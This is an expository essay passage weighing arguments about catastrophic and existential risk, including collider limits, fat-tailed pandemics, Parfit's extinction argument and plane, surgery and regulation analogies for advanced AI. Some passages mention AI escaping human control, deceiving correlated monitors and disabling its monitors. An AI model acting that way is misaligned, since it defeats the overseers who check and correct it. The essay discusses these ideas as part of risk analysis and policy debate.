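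Kent stresses that 1 in 50 million is an upper limit, not an estimate. If physicists' theories are right, the true risk is zero, and so is the expected number of deaths. But he argues that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Another group of physicists derived limits from the survival of the Moon. The weakest of these, based on the most cautious assumptions, was 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of their paper, written before they refined the calculation, described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after criticism from Kent.

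Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly used a similar threshold. According to a 1959 interview, he had decided to stop if the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere or oceans turned out to be more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that threshold would have meant almost 7,000 expected deaths, which sounds less cautious than three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced the three-in-a-million figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up.

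The collider might also have benefits, including discoveries that save lives. Kent accepts that these could make a small risk worth taking, but points out that a risk can be worth taking without being negligible.

### Ebola and ladders

Kent's multiplication works only if the probability is roughly right. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, objects that comparisons with everyday risks often get the probability badly wrong because they use past averages to predict the future. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he criticises people who say that worrying about Ebola is foolish because it has killed only two Americans, far fewer than diabetes or getting tangled in bedsheets. If a newspaper reported that two billion people had died suddenly, he writes, Ebola would be a much more likely cause than diabetes or bedsheets.

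Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, make the same objection to a comparison from the COVID-19 pandemic. John Ioannidis and his colleagues had calculated that in 17 of 24 badly affected places, someone under 65 faced an average daily risk of dying from the virus equivalent to that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues dispute the figures, but mainly argue that the comparison would be misleading even if they were right. Someone with the virus can infect other people, who infect others in turn, whereas a fatal crash doesn't make the neighbours more likely to crash.

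Small differences in how fast a disease spreads become enormous differences in the number of victims. If each patient infects 1.5 others, the twentieth round of infection has about 3,300 new cases. At 2 it has about a million, and at 2.5 about 91 million. Someone who thinks these three rates equally likely should expect about 31 million cases in that round, roughly thirty times the number at the middle rate. In reality, growth slows as people become immune or change their behaviour, but uncertainty about the rate still raises the average.

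Harms that multiply tend to have *heavy tails*, which means that extreme cases are rare but so large that they dominate the total. Suppose outbreaks ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. Then outbreaks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill between 10 million and 100 million. Taleb and colleagues cite an analysis of 72 historical pandemics in which the frequency falls even more slowly as the death toll rises. The worst pandemics would then account for most of the deaths, and an average over a period without one would be far too low.

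A hypothetical disease shows how large the error can be. It kills ten people in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it kills a billion. On average, it kills about a million people a year. Suppose falls kill 10,000 people a year. Someone with fifty years of records has a 95% chance of having seen only ordinary years. They would then conclude that falls are a thousand times as deadly as the disease, when falls are actually a hundredth as deadly.

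The best reply is that this objection applies to bad estimates and doesn't rule out comparing probabilities. Someone who knew about the 1 in 1,000 chance could include it and compare the disease with falls correctly. Taleb and colleagues themselves say that forecasters can sometimes estimate the chance of passing some threshold even when they can't estimate the average. They consider such forecasts useless for managing risk because the forecasts leave out how bad things could get beyond the threshold. That is a serious problem for an insurer, which may face a loss many times larger than it planned for. It is much less serious for extinction, because the death toll can't go any higher. Leigh's comparison, for example, needs only the probability of a catastrophe, which is hard to estimate, and not the average size.

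Taleb's newspaper story shows only that Ebola would be a likely cause if two billion people had died, not that Ebola is likely to kill that many. The 23-year-old's 41% had the same weakness, since it applied only if he died young.

Infectious diseases don't all deserve the same alarm, either. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so hospitals can usually contain it by isolating patients. Taleb and colleagues deny that learning more about a disease lets us ignore its tail, because the scale of a pandemic may change but the shape of the tail won't. But evidence that a disease spreads poorly surely makes two billion deaths less likely. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the list of 72 pandemics left out millions of small outbreaks that died out. Taleb and colleagues replied that their analysis covered only pandemics that killed more than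 a thousand people, and that random selections of 30 from the list gave similar results. This is a good defence of their claim about large pandemics, but it doesn't show how likely a new outbreak is to become one.

So comparing Ebola with household accidents may be fair for an American wondering whether to worry this week. But it is a poor guide for a health agency deciding whether to keep preparing for outbreaks, partly because those preparations may be why so few people have died.

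### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

Kent's 120 expected deaths include only people alive at the time. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that such a count leaves out most of what makes extinction bad. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

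With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills everyone, which is 80 million more. If we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. But Parfit noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If some people survive, nearly all of human history may still be to come.

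Kent roughly estimates that 10^17 people are still to live. This is ten times Bostrom's figure because Kent assumes a population of ten billion at any one time, where Bostrom assumes one billion. Kent's total is ten million times his assumed population. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, quotes a lower estimate, that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%.

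These figures assume that the survivors of the first war recover. Let q be the chance that they do, and F the value of the long future that recovery would make possible. If F is so large that we can ignore the deaths in the war itself, then

difference between peace and the first war = (1 - q)F

difference between the two wars = qF

Let q be the probability that civilisation would recover from a war that killed 99% of people. The step from 99% of people dying to everyone dying is a greater loss than the step from peace to 99% dying only if q is above one half, and it is ten times as great only if q is about 91% or higher. If civilisation would probably never recover, the war that killed 99% would do most of the damage that extinction would. Parfit's claim is therefore strongest if humanity is good at recovering from disasters.

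The claim also depends on humanity lasting a long time after it recovers. Suppose instead that every century carries Ord's one in six risk of extinction. Humanity would then last about 550 years on average, and if the survivors' numbers grew by 1% a year, they would need about 460 years to return to eight billion. Measured in total years of life, the difference between the two wars would still be greater, as Parfit claimed, but the difference between peace and the first war would be about nine-tenths as large.

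Some people reject the whole calculation because they think it is good to help people who exist but not good to bring more people into existence. On this view, if future people are never born, nobody has missed out. Kent considers the loss of future lives bad both for those possible people and for us, who would have no successors, though he concedes that both ideas raise difficulties. Parfit adds that someone who sees little value in a larger sum of happiness could still agree with him, because she might care most about science, art and progress towards a just world. Extinction would end all three, and their greatest achievements may lie in the future.

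For someone who counts only the people alive now, extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, so a one in six chance of it means about 1.3 billion expected deaths. By that count, a war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as extinction, so if the war is twice as likely, she should worry about it almost twice as much. Someone who shares Parfit's view and thinks the survivors would almost certainly recover should worry far more about extinction, even though it is half as likely.

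## From "as likely as" to "so we should act"

Someone who knows how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be still has to decide what to do about it. Writers often try to settle this by pointing to a familiar case where the right choice seems obvious, such as whether to board a dangerous plane.

### The plane

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay for The New York Times, ask readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They then cite a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI. Technology companies, they write, are racing to put the whole of humanity on that plane. As an argument, this comes to:

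1. Half the people who work on AI think there is at least a 10% chance that it will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.
2. Nobody should board a plane if half its engineers think it has a 10% chance of crashing.
3. Building advanced AI is like boarding that plane in every way that matters.
4. So nobody should build advanced AI.

The first premise depends on the survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The questions were different, so the lower share doesn't mean that researchers had become less worried. Few people would board a plane that 38% of its engineers distrusted, so the lower share also makes little difference to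 the argument.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) raised a more serious objection, calling the comparison "wildly misleading". He wrote that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas the AI estimates are made up. But few passengers would feel reassured if engineers had no idea whether their plane was safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a version of the comparison that doesn't depend on an estimate. According to Fortune (2023), he asked an audience whether they would like to board a plane that nobody had ever tested.

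Russell's version assumes that AI, like a plane, should be presumed dangerous until someone shows it is safe. People install new software every day without asking for such proof, and they are usually right not to. So someone who compares AI with an untested plane still needs a separate reason, and there may be a good one, to class it with planes rather than word processors.

The second premise is true of ordinary flights, because passengers have little to gain. A passenger with forty years left to live would lose four of them on average by taking a 10% risk of death, and hardly any holiday is worth that. But people accept large risks for something important. Crews died on two of the 135 space shuttle missions, a rate of 1.5%, and astronauts kept volunteering after the first disaster. Someone trapped on a burning island should board a plane with a 10% risk of death if staying is more dangerous.

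The third premise fails in several ways, not all of which help the companies. A passenger can refuse to board, but someone who objects to superintelligence can't leave the planet. An ordinary player of Russian roulette risks only her own life, but *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Russell as saying that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

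During the September 2026 controversy, Axios published another version, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the *next* generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is closer to what AI researchers were saying, since most of them worried about future systems. A passenger could reasonably stay in her seat and demand that Boeing stop work on the next plane. Similarly, someone can use today's AI and oppose building superintelligence.

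It also matters who is deciding. Russell believes the head of every major AI company would like to "disarm", but none can do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief executive. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a 12% chance if a less careful rival does. By its own estimate, dropping out would raise the risk by two percentage points. Its rivals may all sincerely believe the same about themselves, even though they can't all be the most careful, and then none of them stops. Governments acting together might be able to stop them all, so the plane argument is a better case for a treaty than for one company quitting.

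### Surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure ageing, so refusing to build it isn't safe either.

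He starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Then launching raises life expectancy if

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

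which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a much more modest case, in which a successful launch extends the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60. Launching then raises life expectancy if the risk is below 33%, which is still far above the 10% that makes the plane so alarming.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, because people may do better to wait if safety research makes AI less dangerous over time. Most of his paper is about how long to wait. On most of his assumptions, the best delay is between zero and a few years. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers will have the real system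 to study.

The answer depends heavily on how many people die during the wait. Suppose a system is ready to launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and one more year of research would reduce this to 9%. Bostrom's model turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The share of people alive today who can expect to reach the long life is then

launch now: 90%

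wait a year: 97.5% × 91% = 88.7%

So it is better to launch now. (This ignores the value of the extra year of ordinary life, which is tiny beside 1,400 years.)

But 2.5% is too high for the next few years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population. His model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but many people are young and will probably die decades from now. At 0.8%, waiting a year gives 99.2% × 91% = 90.3%, so waiting is better. The two choices are equally good at a death rate of about 1.1%. As the people alive today get older, more of them will die each year, so the case for waiting another year will weaken.

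The answer also depends on how much future generations matter. In the table below, the long lives of everyone alive today are worth 100 points in total, and all later generations together are worth 0, 100 or 1,000. People alive today lose their share if they die during the wait, but later generations lose theirs only if the launch fails.

| Yearly death rate | Value of later generations | Launch now | Wait a year | Better choice |
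|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | 90.0 | 88.7 | Launch |
| 0.8% | 0 | 90.0 | 90.3 | Wait |
| 2.5% | 100 | 180.0 | 179.7 | Launch |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 990.0 | 998.7 | Wait |

Even at Bostrom's high death rate, waiting becomes better once later generations count for over about 1.3 times as much as people alive today. Someone who cared almost entirely about the distant future would wait much longer than a year. If other dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, she should wait until another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by less than 0.1 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this happens when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 22 years.

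However, waiting has to reduce the risk by enough to justify the delay. If a year of research reduced the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, people who care only about those alive today should launch immediately, even at a death rate of 0.8%.

The surgery comparison therefore works best if the patient is a person alive today, who will die of ageing. Humanity has always survived the ageing of its members by having children. If humanity is the patient, it has no fatal disease, only some risk of an accident, and an operation with a 10% death rate looks reckless.

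Bostrom knows this. His title refers to "existing people", and in the forum version he explains that he had planned to analyse the question from the perspective of reducing existential risk too, but set this aside for work that "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says he thinks the narrow focus lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing ahead while denying that he recommends it, and he worries that policymakers will take the paper literally. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without mentioning that it counts only existing people, and many readers will remember the analogy more easily than the qualification.

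Haggstrom's most important objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds are. Haggstrom thinks requiring permission from everyone would amount to a ban, which may be asking too much. But he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent matters even more because people have different interests in when to launch. A 90-year-old has about a 1 in 6 chance of dying within a year, so if she thinks only of herself, she should want to launch at once. A ten-year-old in a rich country has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a year, so he loses almost nothing by waiting for the risk to fall. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off would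 shorten the best delay. The 90-year-old could have real surgery now and the child could have it later, but a superintelligence launch would expose them both to the risk at the same time.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He suspects that an average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth taking for the chance to live to 1,000, would be astonished at the question rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. Bostrom allows for some caution, accepting that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. But caution about their own lives can't easily explain why people would refuse a 10% risk, because someone who refused for that reason would have to think that 1,400 healthy years are at most 11% better than 40 ordinary ones. It is more likely that she also cares about things the model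 leaves out, such as whether her children survive or whether there will be anyone left at all.

A further reason for doubt comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. In the simple model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore be an improvement, since 4% of 1,400 is 56 years, which is more than 40. Nobody would compare such a launch to surgery. A 96% chance of killing everyone is equally good in the model, but it is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors.

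A patient would also ask about safer treatments. Bostrom agrees that if people could slow ageing without superintelligence, it would make sense to wait much longer, and that narrower AI might help them do so. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. But the plane argument works only if a 10% risk is unacceptable in all circumstances, and he shows that it isn't. Whether people should take the risk in this case depends on the death rate, the benefit of waiting and the value of future generations, which neither comparison can settle.

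### Engine failures and asteroids

People sometimes dismiss existential risk as too unlikely to bother with. They may say that anyone who works on it has fallen for *Pascal's mugging*. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. However little you trust him, he can always promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet looks worthwhile on average, even though doing so would clearly be a mistake.

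Gregory Lewis, in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, agrees that people should be wary of probabilities like one in 10^20. But he argues that one in a million is nothing like that, because people routinely take precautions against risks of about that size. These are some of his rough figures:

| Precaution or action | What it is for | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Training pilots for engine failure | An engine failing during a typical flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
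| The same training | An engine failure causing a fatal crash | At most 1 in a million flights |
| Looking both ways before crossing a road | Serious injury from not looking once | 8 in a million |
| Voting in an election with 10 million voters | Casting the deciding vote | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| Tracking asteroids | A "planet killer" hitting the Earth this century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |

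His argument is roughly this:

1. People are often right to take precautions against a one in a million chance of disaster.
2. If a probability is large enough to act on in one case, it can't be too small to consider in another.
3. Existential risk is much higher than one in a million, and people's chance of reducing it may be too.
4. So nobody should dismiss existential risk just because it is unlikely.

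One difficulty with the first premise is that airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so if engine failure crashed one flight in a million, there would be dozens of crashes every year. Airline regulators are therefore preventing accidents that would almost certainly happen, whereas extinction can happen only once.

Lewis anticipates part of this. Crossing a road without looking carries a risk of 8 in a million each time, but someone who did it once a day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of serious injury. He therefore suggests that a risk is worth considering if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of adding it up. Extinction can't be added up over repeated events, but it can be added up over people, since a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Asteroid tracking is also a precaution against a single,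 very rare event, and most people are glad that someone does it.

The third premise contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The risk of catastrophe may be 10%, but the chance that a particular person prevents it is far smaller. Gowers gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced just after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Gowers advises. Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives depends on mathematicians reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If a hundred mathematicians achieved that between them, each would on average have reduced it by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times Lewis's threshold.

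But nobody knows whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much. This is the main objection to comparing existential risk with seat belts and spare engines, whose effects people can measure. Crash records show that seat belts save lives, and test flights can show that an airliner flies on one engine, but there are no records of extinctions that safety research prevented.

Some precautions might backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could make things worse, such as moving the work to less careful countries or making governments compete harder. Suppose a campaign for a pause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing one. The net reduction in risk is only 1 in 110,000. If the campaign were slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, it would do more harm than good.

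Aviation safety and work on extinction risk differ less than they seem to. Nobody can say how many crashes a particular pilot's pre-flight briefing prevents, and Lewis suspects that a pilot who skipped one would usually manage without it. Engineers also put spare systems in aircraft because they expected them to help, before there were enough accidents to prove it. But we can measure the combined effect of all these precautions in the falling number of crashes. We can't do the same for work on extinction, because we would expect most centuries to pass without a catastrophe whether or not the work did any good.

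So the objection is a reason to discount the benefits, and perhaps to prefer precautions that people can test on a smaller scale, but not to ignore the problem. If the mathematicians' figure of 0.1 points were ten times too high, each of the hundred would still reach Lewis's threshold. If it were a thousand times too high, each would fall well short, though all hundred together would just reach it.

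Lewis thinks existential risk could turn out to be as unlikely as a bridge collapse and still deserve attention, but he accepts that whether it deserves more attention than other problems is a separate question. Someone who thinks airlines spend too much on safety can reject his examples, but her objection would be that the benefits are too small for the cost, not that anyone who considers a one in a million risk is being mugged.

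### Limits for planes, reactors and AI

Regulators don't merely take such risks seriously. They also set limits on them, and some people want similar limits for AI:

1. Governments don't let companies operate planes or reactors unless the risk of disaster is below a strict limit.
2. Advanced AI could do far more harm than any plane or reactor.
3. So the limit for AI should be at least as strict.
4. Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above any such limit.
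5. So governments shouldn't let companies build advanced AI.

The limits are strict. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration says any failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. It also sets a goal by comparing risks. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents, an added risk of about one in two million a year.

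These figures don't apply directly to extinction, because they cover different outcomes. Damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas a one in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would mean about 800,000 expected deaths a year. Even the limit for nearby residents would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year if it applied to everyone on Earth. But Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, about 1% a year, is 20,000 times that limit. If such estimates are meaningful at all, the fourth premise would hold for almost any choice of limit.

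The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT have proposed that AI companies calculate the *Compton constant*, which they define as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed calculation of the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report on the proposal, says Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. It is unclear exactly what has a 90% chance of happening, because an AI could pose a threat without causing extinction or even escaping human control.

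Compton's figure is the best-known estimate by a scientist of the risk of ending the world, but it is a strange model for a safety standard because he may have made it up rather than calculated it. He recalled that the risk had turned out slightly below his limit of three in a million, but PC Gamer gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of that. The physicists did have good theoretical reasons to think the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, and those were a much better basis for going ahead than his figure.

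A limit is useful only if someone can check whether a company has met it. Engineers check an airliner by measuring how often its parts fail and calculating how often they would fail together, because waiting a billion hours would take 114,000 years. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Such calculations can go wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in its first two years of service, killing 346 people, partly because the company had wrongly assumed that pilots would react quickly enough to a fault. But investigators found the mistake, and engineers could correct it.

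AI has no parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards may not fail independently either, because a system that can deceive one monitor could probably deceive another of the same kind. Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. If that is right, people could only guess whether a system met a limit of one in a million, and a company could hire whoever gave the lowest estimate.

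Governments could instead put the burden of proof on the companies. In a 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell says that companies working towards superintelligence must prove that it is safe and benefits people. He admits that "safe" is hard to define precisely for AI, though fairly simple to define for a plane. Until someone finds a definition and a way to test it, such a rule would be a ban, which may appeal to someone who puts great weight on future generations but not to someone who is 90. Bostrom thinks that a rule allowing AGI once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standard would be difficult to write precisely enough.

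A government can also regulate a danger without measuring its probability. Russell complained in 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems". Food inspectors check fridge temperatures and whether cooks wash their hands, without calculating the chance that a sandwich will kill someone. Similar rules for AI might require companies to test whether a model can help make weapons, keep it from disabling its monitors, and report accidents. A company could follow all these rules and still build something catastrophic, since nobody knows which precautions would be enough. But inspectors could at least tell whether the company was following them.

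### Adding up the costs and benefits

Governments can also decide how much to spend on safety by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't rely on analogies. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2025) defend this method and argue that it would lead governments to spend much more on preventing global catastrophes. Their argument doesn't require anyone to value distant generations.

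This kind of analysis starts with what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use roughly that value when they decide whether a safer road is worth building.

To see how this applies to a global catastrophe, suppose that a ten-year programme costs the United States $400 billion and reduces the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, that prevents 340,000 American deaths on average, so

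benefit = 340,000 × $13 million = $4.4 trillion

which is eleven times the cost, even though it leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born. The programme would cost about $1,200 per American, and each would get a reduction in risk worth $13,000.

The obvious objection is that the 0.1 percentage points is a made-up figure, and any programme looks worthwhile if the assumed effect is large enough. Nobody has experience with spending on this scale, either. The world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, according to a study cited in the same review, and nobody knows how much of $400 billion people could spend well.

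But the guess is easier to debate if we do the calculation in reverse. The programme pays for itself if it reduces the risk by at least 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000. The review cites a finding that ordinary disaster prevention returns a median of about four dollars for every dollar spent. To match that, the programme would have to reduce the risk by about 0.036 percentage points. A sceptic can then explain why she thinks even that reduction is too optimistic, instead of arguing about whether AI is more like a plane or an operation.

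The method is less reliable for large risks. At $13 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $4.4 quadrillion, which is about 150 years of the country's economic output and more than anyone could pay. The $13 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, so it is reasonable to use it for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk but not for certain extinction.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* counts far more people than one country's living citizens. Its main calculation gives every future generation the same weight as the present one, over a period on the scale of a million years. With so many lives at stake, even huge sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in risk would look worthwhile, and few voters would agree to them. Counting only living citizens avoids this, and the $400 billion programme would still narrowly pass if it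 worked only a tenth as well as assumed.

Slowing AI down needs a separate calculation, because a delay could also lose lives that AI would have saved. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could prevent most deaths, then a year's delay would lose up to 62 million lives. If the risk of extinction starts at 10% and we count only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce that risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. A government could therefore have good reason to spend heavily on safety research and still be unsure whether to support a pause.
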